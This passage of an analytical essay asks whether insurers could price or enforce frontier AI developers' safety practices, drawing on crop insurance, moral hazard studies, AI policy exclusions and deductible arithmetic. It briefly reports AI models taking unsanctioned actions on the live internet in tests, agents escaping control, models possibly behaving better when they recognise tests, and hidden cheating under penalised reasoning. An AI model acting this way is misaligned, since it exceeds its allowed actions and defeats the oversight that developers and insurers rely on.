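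Most practices are harder to check than seed was. A leaf either has the trait or doesn't, and that can still be checked weeks after planting, whereas good weed control is a matter of degree and timing. If RMA offered a discount for weed control, AIPs would have to judge it even on farms that never made a claim, and some of those farmers would dispute the result. When good practice is only a condition for paying a claim, the AIP can usually wait until there is a loss to investigate.

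The subsidy makes this effort less worthwhile for farmers. A 5% discount on the $31.59 premium would save $1.58 an acre, but the government would keep 60% of that through a smaller subsidy. The farmer would save 63 cents an acre, or about $316 on 500 acres, which might not pay for the time spent on paperwork and an inspection.

RMA could still price practices directly. As irrigation shows, it can charge different rates for a practice that is easy to identify and has a long history of claims. Coble and colleagues suggested that RMA collect more data on practices likely to affect risk. The best candidates for a new discount would be precautions that, like the choice of seed, an inspector can confirm cheaply and a farmer can't undo afterward.

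## Whether an insurer could price a developer's safety practices

The fourth premise requires an insurer to know how much a practice reduces losses. The Risk Management Agency (RMA) can charge different rates for irrigated and unirrigated corn because it has many years of claims from both. No insurer has a similar claims record for frontier AI developers. During 2026, many insurers prepared to stop covering AI under their ordinary business policies.

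### General policies are dropping AI

Many businesses have had insurance against some AI losses without asking for it. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that their liability and cyber policies covered these losses because nothing in them excluded AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI". The insurers had not charged for the risk because the standard policies predate it.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard wording that most US general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning models that produce content such as text, images or code. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

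- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed one that applies even if the claimant only alleges that AI played a part. A defendant could therefore lose its cover just because a lawyer mentions AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,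 Marsh CEO Says*.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Those figures overstate how much cover insurers have withdrawn so far, because approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for one, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Jergler notes that nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal. In November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, described the exclusions as spreading and warned that most customers had not checked their cover.

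An exclusion doesn't reward care, because a company that tests its AI thoroughly loses the same coverage as one that doesn't. The insurer also has no reason to check how thoroughly a company tests.

### Cover for businesses that use AI

A small specialist market sells the cover that general insurers are removing. Its customers are mostly businesses that use AI or build products on it. CSIS gives these examples:

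| Insurer | Losses covered | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | On sale since 2018 |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented answers, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer; requires AIUC-1 certification |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | For medium-sized and large businesses |
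| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

Munich Re's product comes closest to pricing a practice. The company insures an AI tool for screening mortgages, for example, after evaluating the tool. The tool repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, so its error rate is as measurable as a crop yield, and an insurer can test the tool before setting a price.

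*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type rather than accepting or refusing them all. Some specialise in covering poor performance by AI systems, for instance, and others in copyright or deepfakes. The paper relied on what insurers say publicly, so an actual contract might cover less.

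Cyber insurers are also revising their policies. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report that it is unsettled whether an AI agent acting on its own counts as an attacker under the usual definitions. The answer would matter to a company in Hugging Face's position that claimed on its own cyber policy.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI is insurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right about businesses that use AI. But the insurer of a hospital that uses a chatbot learns mainly how the hospital uses it, and very little about how the developer tested the model.

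The developer's own insurer may not see the hospital's loss either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. Under those terms, a hospital that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI.

### Cover for frontier developers

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, the best-known figure for a frontier developer. Semafor notes that accounts of the amount differed. California's SB 53 counts $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe, so even the full $300 million would pay for less than a third of the damage from the smallest such catastrophe.

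Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said that insurers aren't yet willing to put enough money at risk to cover developers of frontier models. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Kalinich had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage.

AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to EconoFact. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly explored captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can spread the cost of a loss over several years. But unless the captive passes some of the risk to an outside reinsurer, no other insurer has a financial reason to question the developer's safety practices.

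Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before a planned sale of shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers might lack the expertise as well as the money.

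Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, picks out some more ordinary disclosures. Anthropic has promised to compensate others with no upper limit, insurance for its directors and officers is getting more expensive, and its insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Companies list many unlikely dangers in these filings, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the warning is not a forecast. The copyright settlement is stronger evidence because it shows that a developer's losses have already exceeded its insurance, even without a catastrophe.

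### How long it would take to measure one precaution

An insurer that offers a discount for a precaution needs to estimate how many losses the precaution prevents. Suppose developers without the precaution each have 0.2 insurable incidents a year, or one every five years, and the precaution halves this to 0.1. The insurer compares a group of developers that take the precaution with a group of the same size that don't. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing one if the precaution does nothing.

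If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, they follow a Poisson distribution. The usual approximation for comparing two such rates, with a two-sided test, is:

developer-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 + 0.1) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 235

A developer-year is one developer observed for one year. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. Five developers split evenly between two groups would average 2.5 developer-years per group each year, so the insurer would need about 94 years.

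The losses that worry people most are also rarer than one incident every five years. If the precaution halved the annual chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the same formula would give about 47,000 developer-years per group. Five developers would take almost 19,000 years to supply enough data for both groups.

The crop programme sold 2.54 million policies in 2025, more than 5,000 times the 470 developer-years that the two groups need in the first example. RMA has enough farms for a fair comparison, even though it would need many more than 470 because one drought affects many farms at once and farms differ in soil and weather.

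Insurers could start with a guess and adjust it as claims came in, without meeting a scientist's standard of proof, but they would still learn slowly. After ten years, the five developers would have had about five incidents without the precaution and two or three with it. Even though the precaution halves the rate, there would be about a 23% chance that the group using it had at least as many incidents as the other group. An insurer that adjusted its discount to match would sometimes charge developers more for using a precaution that works.

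### Models change, and losses can arrive together

The calculation assumes that the precaution works equally well throughout the period it covers, but developers replace their models within months. A filter that halved incidents when a model could only answer questions might prevent few incidents with a model that runs its own code for a day. Crop yield records also become outdated, which is why RMA uses at most ten years of them, but a farm's soil and climate change much more slowly than a developer's models.

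Many businesses also use the same few models, so one fault could produce many claims at once. Take an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the customers rely on one model and the only risk is a fault that hits them all, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. If it collected $12 million a year in premiums, it would need more than 80 years to save $1 billion.

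An insurer of AI developers could face many claims at once, as private crop insurers did during regional droughts. Selling policies in more places spreads the risk of drought, but it would not spread the risk of a faulty model in the same way, because the model could affect customers on every continent.

Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only truly new problem for insurers among the AI risks they studied. CSIS similarly argues that a cyberattack on one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. Schwarcz and Wolff consider the problem less new, since an attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service could also harm organisations in every country. They report that cyber insurers have responded by limiting the risk they take on and keeping deductibles high. That history suggests insurers can sell some cover when many customers depend on the same system,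 but not nearly enough for the worst case.

### The first loss data

*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) gives an early picture of where losses are occurring, based on 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. It reports that deepfakes and copyright disputes are the leading sources, while businesses that deploy AI hardly appear in the data.

Copyright and deepfake cases would be of limited use in pricing a developer's safety practices. A copyright suit usually depends on what material the developer copied, and a deepfake typically involves someone deliberately misusing a tool. An insurer could learn little from either about whether testing before release or guarding model weights prevents losses.

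To turn those 713 incidents into a rate, an insurer also needs to know how much AI use produced them. To price a practice, it needs to know which of the companies involved followed it. RMA has both kinds of information for irrigation because every farmer, including those who never make a claim, reports the insured acres and the practice.

The size of a typical loss is just as uncertain. CSIS lists an award of 812 Canadian dollars over Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An average of the three would not help an insurer price any of them, because they are different kinds of loss. Criminals used the deepfake to deceive Arup's staff, and the settlement was about pirated books, but CSIS presents all three as examples of the same failure, an AI system confidently generating false content.

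Insurers know they are short of data. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and reported that most of their answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data".

### What happened in cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have trouble pricing or improving AI safety, because insurers have had trouble doing either for cybersecurity. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough to produce good data.

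Cyber insurers started with little information because the law required companies to report breaches of personal data but few other attacks. Most early policies therefore covered only data breaches. Insurers later built up their own claims records, but attackers changed their methods. An unexpected surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

They also have trouble judging a customer's security. Most rely on long questionnaires, which can miss how a company has set up a safeguard, as in the Travelers case. Because insurers can't measure security well, they set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improves its defences often pays no less. Insurers could inspect more closely, but brokers and customers push them to keep the process simple, and a strict insurer risks losing business to a more lenient one.

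Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers could end up helping customers avoid liability rather than prevent harm, for example by bringing in lawyers early to keep damaging information out of court. They would rather have governments require incident reports, which could eventually give insurers better data too.

A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers has to use a cheap questionnaire, but an insurer with five large frontier developers as customers could pay for a proper audit of each. Competition among insurers could be a bigger problem than in cyber insurance, however, because an insurer that upset one developer could lose a fifth of its customers.

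It is harder to establish whether the safeguards that cyber insurers require have reduced claims. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their claims, and found that several common safeguards were associated with fewer incidents. That supports requiring them. But companies with good safeguards may also have better staff, and they might have adopted the safeguards without an insurer's prompting. A fall in claims after insurers tightened their requirements would also be ambiguous, because insurers often raise deductibles and narrow cover at the same time.

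A better test would be for an insurer to require a safeguard from a random half of its new customers and compare the two groups. A cyber insurer has enough customers to try this, but an insurer of frontier developers does not.

### Pricing without a claims history

Insurers could set a rough price from features that are easy to observe, such as an AI developer's revenue, the number of people using its models, and whether its agents can spend money or run code. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation did something similar when it charged organic farmers a 5% surcharge before measuring their extra risk. This method can produce a premium quickly, but it mostly measures how much AI a developer sells and what the AI can do. Two developers of the same size would pay about the same even if only one tested its models properly.

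Tests can supply data much faster than claims can. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, according to CSIS. To detect a precaution that halved that rate, an insurer would need about 535 runs each with and without the precaution, using the same 80% and 5% requirements. A developer could repeat these runs for each new model. The insurer would learn whether the precaution changed behaviour in the test, but it would still have to guess the dollar value of the claims that each unsanctioned action represents. The results could also mislead the insurer if models recognise tests and behave better in them.

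Near misses are events that could have caused a loss but didn't. If they were 100 times as common as insurable incidents, a precaution that halved them would cut a developer's near misses from 20 a year to 10. The insurer would then need only about 2.4 developer-years of data with the precaution and 2.4 without it, which five developers could supply in less than a year. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which suggests that near misses are common enough to count.

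An insurer could use near misses to price a precaution only if the precaution reduces near misses and losses in the same proportion. A rule that stops agents from deleting files might eliminate most near misses and do nothing to prevent the theft of a model. Charging more for each near miss would also penalise developers that look for them, and a developer could lower its premium by monitoring its agents less.

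Aviation reduces that problem by collecting reports in confidence. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and receives tens of thousands of reports a year. It removes identifying details, and people who report get some protection from enforcement. A July 2026 report with 37 co-authors, from AIUC, insurers, AI developers and elsewhere, recommended a similar voluntary database for AI. Such a database could show which failures are common, but an insurer couldn't use anonymous reports to set one developer's premium. There are also so few frontier developers that the details of a major incident would often identify the company.

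When a disaster has rarely or never happened, insurers usually rely on scenarios in which experts describe how things could go wrong and estimate the probability and cost. If experts put the annual chance of a $1 billion loss between one in 1,000 and one in 50, the expected cost is between $1 million and $20 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth between $500,000 and $10 million a year. Such scenarios can help an insurer decide how large a policy it can safely sell, but they are too imprecise to determine whether the discount for a precaution should be 5% or 40%.

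An insurer would reward openness, without pricing individual practices, if it charged more to developers that refused an audit, on the assumption that they had something to hide. Suppose three developers each have expected claims of $4 million a year and two each have expected claims of $14 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each of them the average, $8 million, before expenses. If audits identify the three safer developers, the insurer can charge them $4 million each and has to charge the other two $14 million each.

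That example assumes that an audit can sort developers by risk and that the insurer knows both figures, neither of which is true today. An insurer could still add a surcharge based on judgement, though it should charge developers for refusing auditors access rather than for keeping information from the public. A developer could also go without insurance, which would be tempting if the policy covered only a small part of its possible losses.

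The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because access to the most capable models was restricted and public benchmarks no longer distinguished between them. CSIS considers this lack of information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI and recommends licensing private auditors to fix it. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that licensing proposal, sponsored the CSIS research.

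### GovAI's plan

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan published by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates. A $1 billion limit would be 20 times the current maximum for specialist policies, which is $50 million.

The plan has eight parts: collecting incident data, modelling catastrophes, writing standards, designing contracts, selecting risks, pricing, monitoring, and managing claims. One of its precedents is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims to learn how patients were harmed. The project is encouraging because it shows how claims data can improve standards of practice as well as pricing. But the anaesthetists could study thousands of similar injuries, and frontier AI has no comparable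 body of cases.

The plan is more plausible for everyday failures of AI agents, which businesses use in large numbers, than for disasters caused by frontier models. GovAI treats the two separately. For risks such as biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI, it wants special arrangements, possibly including government backstops and an insurer owned by the developers. It also acknowledges that agents' abilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability and that incidents are becoming more severe.

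### Requiring a practice without pricing it

The crop programme mostly avoids the pricing problem by making good practice a condition of being paid, and an AI insurer could do the same. It could refuse to insure a developer that left its private model weights unprotected, and it wouldn't need to calculate how much protection reduces expected claims. Some insurers already do a little of this for businesses that use AI. CSIS reports that, as a condition of cover, Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI.

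Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several ways for insurers to influence their customers besides individual pricing, including monitoring them, requiring particular practices, refusing claims when a customer breaks the terms, and paying for safety research. Trout, who works at AIUC, argues that insurers can adjust their prices and requirements as they become more confident about a risk. On this view, a crude first price is acceptable because the insurer can correct it later.

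Insurers still need an overall premium, but it can be crude if the policy has a limit. If an insurer sells $50 million of cover and thinks the annual chance of a full loss is between 1% and 5%, the expected cost is between $500,000 and $2.5 million. It could charge $3 million and know that it will never pay more than $50 million in claims. The price would be a poor guide to the developer's safety, and a careful developer would probably pay too much, but the insurer could still attach conditions to the policy.

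Schwarcz and Wolff's objection still applies to those conditions, because an insurer that doesn't know which safeguards work may require the wrong ones. Penalizing a model's written reasoning, for example, is a plausible precaution, but it made cheating harder to see when Google did it by accident. An insurer is less likely to make this mistake if it requires precautions that experts broadly agree on, such as securing private weights and reporting serious incidents.

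An insurer could later offer a discount for a precaution that tests strongly support, much as RMA relied on field trials when it cut premiums for farmers who planted certain corn seed. RMA could compare those trials with later claims from thousands of farms, but an AI insurer would have to repeat the tests on each new model, preferably with someone other than the developer running them.

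## Whether insured parties take less care

The fifth premise is that an insurer's checks increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it. Economists have studied moral hazard in crop insurance for more than thirty years, looking at what insured farmers spend on their crops, how much they claim, and how much extreme heat damages their crops.

### Fertiliser and pesticides

Two of the best-known studies reached opposite conclusions. Horowitz and Lichtenberg's *Insurance, Moral Hazard, and Chemical Use in Agriculture* (1993) found that insured corn farmers in the Midwest applied 19% more nitrogen per acre than uninsured ones, spent 21% more on pesticides, and treated 7% more land with herbicides and 63% more with insecticides. Smith and Goodwin's *Crop Insurance, Moral Hazard, and Agricultural Chemical Use* (1996) found that insured farmers growing unirrigated wheat in Kansas used fewer chemicals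 than uninsured ones. They spent $4.23 an acre less on fertiliser, according to Regmi, Briggeman and Featherstone's review, *Effects of crop insurance on farm input use* (2022).

Both results could be right, because some inputs make a farm's income riskier and others make it safer. An input increases risk if it adds more to the harvest in good conditions than in bad ones. Suppose $20 of extra nitrogen per acre adds 15 bushels in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. At $4.50 a bushel, the farmer gains $47.50 an acre in the wet year and loses $20 in the dry one. A cautious farmer without insurance might skip the extra nitrogen to avoid losing another $20 in a year when the crop fails. Insurance offsets some of the loss in a dry year, so an insured farmer may apply more.

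An insecticide can work the other way. Suppose a $25 spray raises the harvest from 100 to 120 bushels an acre in a bad year for insects. An uninsured farmer gains $65 by spraying. A farmer with a guarantee of 135 bushels who sprays harvests $90 more corn but receives $90 less in indemnity, and so loses the $25 spent on the spray.

*The behavioral effects of index insurance in fisheries* (Grimes, Costello and Plantinga, 2026) separates two incentives. Policyholders may take more risk because insurance protects their income, or they may act to make a payment more likely. Rainfall insurance removes the second incentive, unless someone tampers with the gauge. Ordinary crop insurance has both, and they can have opposite effects on fertiliser use. The same input can also raise risk at one application rate and lower it at another.

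Farmers also choose whether to insure, which makes the comparisons harder to interpret. A farmer who plans to spend heavily on a crop has more to lose, and so may buy insurance. Smith and Goodwin argued that the earlier study had ignored this, and used a method that allowed for insurance and spending decisions affecting each other. But both studies compared different farms, which may also have differed in soil or in their owners' attitudes to risk.

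Regmi, Briggeman and Featherstone followed the same Kansas farms over time, using 30,187 annual records from 1993 to 2016. They matched insured farms with similar uninsured ones, and separately used the repeated records to account for lasting differences between farms. Insured farms spent more per acre on chemicals and seed, which could add up to $6,100 a farm, or just under 3% of the average farm's production. Among insured farms, raising the level of cover had no significant effect on chemical use.

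The effect on spending therefore seems modest, and its direction is uncertain. Spending is also an imperfect measure of care, since extra nitrogen may help the farmer's corn but harm the river it washes into.

### Larger claims and greater losses from heat

*An Expected-Indemnity Approach to the Measurement of Moral Hazard in Crop Insurance* (Coble, Knight and colleagues, 1997) measured claims instead of inputs. It used five years of records from Kansas wheat farms and found that moral hazard affected indemnities in poor years but had no significant effect in good ones. This fits the farmer's incentive to take care, which is weakest once the harvest has fallen below the guarantee.

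Annan and Schlenker (2015), in *Federal Crop Insurance and the Disincentive to Adapt to Extreme Heat*, combined county corn and soybean yields from 1989 to 2013 with the share of land insured, and also found that insured crops were significantly more sensitive to extreme heat than uninsured ones. The premium subsidy rose from 20% to 60% over that period, so many farmers probably bought insurance because it had become cheaper rather than because their risk had risen. That makes the comparison more convincing, but the newly insured land may still have been more vulnerable to heat.

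Regmi, Tack and Featherstone, in *Does crop insurance influence crop yield impacts of warming temperatures?*, found a similar pattern on individual Kansas farms. Insured unirrigated corn was 38% more sensitive to extreme heat than uninsured corn. In their warming scenario, yields fell by 16.7% for insured corn and 11.8% for uninsured corn. The gap was smaller for wheat, with yields falling by 6.0% for insured wheat and 4.4% for uninsured wheat.

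### Payments for fields nobody planted

Prevented planting coverage pays farmers when bad weather stops them from planting by a set date. Suppose flooding keeps a farmer off 20 acres with an approved yield of 100 bushels an acre, 75% coverage and an insured price of $3. If the policy pays 60% of the guarantee for unplanted land, the farmer receives 0.60 × 0.75 × $3 × 100 × 20, or $2,700. Weeks later, an adjuster may have trouble establishing whether the field was too wet to plant.

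Wu, Goodwin and Coble (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Subsidized Crop Insurance*, tested whether market conditions affected these claims. Weather alone should determine whether a farmer can plant, so expected crop prices and fertiliser costs should make no difference once the analysis accounts for the weather. They used county records and this model:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β′x

Here p is the chance that an insured acre goes unplanted, x is a list of weather and market measures, and β gives the effect of each. A statistical method chose the most useful weather measures from 305 candidates.

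Claims for corn, soybeans, cotton and some other crops rose when expected prices fell or fertiliser costs rose. The effects were much stronger in the Prairie Pothole Region, a wet area covering parts of five states from Iowa to Montana. A 1% rise in fertiliser costs increased the odds that an insured acre of corn went unplanted by about 0.3% nationally and 4.8% in that region.

Wu and colleagues estimate that the same 1% rise would add $52.2 million a year to prevented planting payments for corn in the region, which looks too high. If 4.8% more claims cost $52.2 million, payments for the region's corn would already total about $1.1 billion a year. But by their own figures, payments for all crops nationwide averaged about $1 billion.

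The study doesn't compare insured farmers with uninsured ones, so farmers' choice of whether to insure is less of a problem than in the chemical studies. The price effect suggests that some farmers received payments for land they could have planted. It doesn't show that insurance caused every decision not to plant, because an uninsured farmer might also be less willing to plant in mud when corn is cheap.

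The payments may have been too generous. Wu and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate that they were more than 1.5 times the costs farmers had incurred before planting corn or cotton. USDA's Office of Inspector General reviewed 192 policy files and reported in 2013 that more than $43 million of the payments in them lacked full supporting evidence. The Risk Management Agency (RMA) cut the payment rate for corn from 60% to 55% in 2017.

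### What this shows about the good farming practice rule

These studies observed farmers whose insurers could already refuse to pay for losses caused by poor practice. None of them compares these farmers with similar farmers who were not subject to this rule, so they show what neglect remains under the rule but cannot measure how much it prevents.

In theory, the rule could restore all of the farmer's incentive to spray for insects. If the farmer doesn't spray and the approved insurance provider (AIP) counts the 20 lost bushels as harvested, the indemnity falls by $90. Spraying costs $25, so it leaves the farmer $65 better off, the same as without insurance. But this depends on the AIP noticing that the farmer didn't spray. A farmer who cared only about that year's average profit would spray if the chance of losing the $90 was above 28% (25 ÷ 90).

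The rule does less to make farmers guard against heat. A corn hybrid can produce the approved yield in normal weather and still do badly in a heatwave, so a farmer could choose it over a more heat-tolerant one and follow good farming practice. The rule also matters little for prevented planting claims, since there may be no crop to inspect.

The programme also gives farmers a reason to take care even if nobody inspects them, because a poor harvest this year lowers the approved yield used to set their future guarantees. According to IANR News (2018), a University of Nebraska study found almost no moral hazard once it accounted for this effect.

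The insecticide example shows why. Losing 20 bushels lowers a ten-year average by two bushels and a 75% guarantee by 1.5 bushels, or $6.75 an acre. If the farmer made claims in three of the next ten years, the lower guarantee would cost $20.25 an acre, nearly as much as the spray. The lower guarantee would matter less to a farmer about to retire. The Nebraska result assumes that farmers take these future losses into account, so it does not refute the studies of actual claims and yields.

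The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from a different rule, which penalizes second crops. Before 2000, farmers planted a second crop on about 36% of the land for which they claimed prevented planting. The Agricultural Risk Protection Act of 2000 lowered the approved yield of farmers who did this, and their payment can also fall to 35% of the full amount. The inspector general later found second crops on only 0.01% of such land. Wu and colleagues infer that many farmers had never intended to plant, but the penalties alone could explain the drop. Either way, farmers seem to respond strongly when a rule clearly affects their payment.

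A better test of the good farming practice rule would use a place where RMA changed how it judged a farming method. For example, after RMA's decision about fallow land in Baca County, researchers could have compared planting and claims there with those in similar nearby counties.

### When insurance can increase care

Trout offers a model for deciding whether insurance reduces harm overall. It starts from the level of care that is best for society, where another dollar of precaution prevents exactly a dollar of harm. Distortions such as fierce competition can keep actual care below that level. Insurance reduces care through moral hazard, while the insurer's efforts to prevent losses increase it. Insurance has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect" if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

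An insurer can achieve more when an AI developer's safety spending is further below the right level to begin with. Suppose one should spend $100 million a year on safety, but competition has reduced this to $60 million. If moral hazard then cuts spending by $10 million and the insurer's requirements add $25 million, spending rises to $75 million. If the developer were already spending $98 million, the insurer could add at most $2 million of useful spending, and requirements too weak to offset the moral hazard would reduce spending.

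The table applies Trout's list of distortions to a corn farmer and follows Trout's own assessment of frontier developers.

| Distortion | Corn farmer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Too few assets to pay for the harm (being judgment-proof) | Weak, because the farmer's own crop is at stake | Weak for the richest companies, stronger for startups |
| Competition | Weak, because neglecting a crop wins no customers | Strong, because developers are racing for customers and safety research also helps rivals |
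| Buyers who can't judge quality | Weak, because buyers can test grain | Moderate, because customers notice everyday errors but may miss rare dangers |
| Collective action problems | Moderate, because weeds and pests spread to neighbours | Strong, because one company's disaster could damage the whole industry |
| Financial distress | Moderate, because a farmer short of cash may skip a spray | Strong for startups that fear falling behind more than a rare lawsuit |
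| Hope of a government rescue | Moderate, because Congress has paid disaster aid | Growing, because governments see AI as vital |
| Psychological biases | Weaker, because most farmers have lived through a drought | Strong, because the industry is young and many founders are optimistic |

Farmers have strong reasons to look after their crops even without insurance, so insurance can do little to make them more careful. The good farming practice rule mostly limits how much insurance weakens those reasons. Crop insurance is therefore a precedent for containing moral hazard, but it is much weaker evidence that an insurer could get a careless AI developer to take proper care.

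A frontier developer has more room to improve than a farmer, because others would bear much of the harm. Trout sees the most room for improvement in preventing rare disasters that hurt people who aren't the developer's customers. Customers can leave a company whose chatbot keeps making mistakes, but they are less likely to notice that it has neglected a one-in-1,000 danger. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

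Trout had expected the main distortion to be that developers could not pay for the harm they caused. But a $20 billion liability, about the most that insurers could cover, seemed very unlikely to bankrupt Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, though many startups might not survive it. Trout's company figures are from 2025 and now outdated, but the contrast between large companies and startups probably still holds.

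Evidence from other kinds of insurance gives the model some support. Trout reports that liability cover for frequent, minor pollution has at best reduced harm slightly and has sometimes increased it, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. In a study of American car insurance, safer drivers were more likely to volunteer for monitoring, and those who volunteered became 30% safer once it began. This is encouraging for audits, although a developer required to accept one might respond less willingly.

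Insurance also failed to prevent the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose operator already had liability insurance from a specialist insurer. Nobody knows whether there would have been more accidents without such insurance.

A strong distortion gives an insurer an opportunity to improve safety, but the insurer must know which precautions to require and be able to check them. Trout thinks insurers are unlikely to achieve much with frontier developers unless governments intervene, preferably by requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialist insurer they own.

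### How large a deductible would have to be

A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays. With 75% coverage, a farmer bears the first 25% of a lost crop. On 500 acres with an approved yield of 180 bushels per acre and a price of $4.50 a bushel, a normal crop is worth $405,000 and the deductible is $101,250. This potential loss gives the farmer a strong reason to protect the crop.

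Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. The table shows how different deductibles would compare with that revenue.

| Deductible | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.02% | Less than 2 hours |
| $300 million | 0.6% | About 2 days |
| $5 billion | 10% | About 5 weeks |
| $12.5 billion | 25% | 3 months |

To match the farmer's share, OpenAI would need a deductible of $12.5 billion, more than 40 times the $300 million of AI cover it reportedly had in 2025. OpenAI has to pay for any loss above its policy limit, so such a small policy probably does little to make it less careful. But an insurer that offers so little cover has little power to demand better practices.

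Revenue overstates what OpenAI can easily afford, because the company is still losing money. "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (The Next Web, November 2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, or about $118 million a day. A $300 million deductible would equal less than three days of losses at that rate, so it might not change much at a company willing to lose that much to compete.

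A deductible would affect a smaller developer sooner. For a startup with $100 million of revenue, the farmer's share would be $25 million. If the startup didn't have the money, the insurer or the victims would have to bear that part of the loss.

Some legal scholars see a deductible as just a gap in coverage, not a way to encourage care. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a large effect, and cites evidence from health insurance. Patients, however, repeatedly decide whether a visit to the doctor is worth the charge. A deductible could work similarly for common AI failures. If a developer's agents caused 20 insured incidents a year, a $10 million deductible on each would cost it $200 million, and halving the incidents would save it $100 million.

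For rare disasters, even a huge deductible gives a developer little financial reason to take care. Suppose a precaution reduces the annual chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. With a $12.5 billion deductible, the precaution saves the developer an average of $6.25 million a year. If the disaster would cause $100 billion of harm, the precaution prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year. A developer that considered only its deductible would not pay $10 million a year for the precaution, though fear of bankruptcy or of losing customers might change its mind.

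Trout doubts that money alone would change the behaviour of the people in charge. Trout suspects, though only on intuition, that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. If they believe that winning the AI race will decide humanity's future, the prospect of a larger bill after an accident may not slow them down.

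Once a loss exceeds the deductible, the developer also has little financial reason to contain the accident. The insurer could instead pay only 80% of each dollar above the deductible, up to the policy limit. Then, if runaway agents were causing $50 million of damage a day, stopping them a day earlier would save the developer $10 million. Sharing losses this way would do little to prevent a rare disaster, so the insurer would have to rely mainly on precautions it could check beforehand, such as keeping dangerous tests off the internet.

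## Who pays for losses and who chooses the verifier

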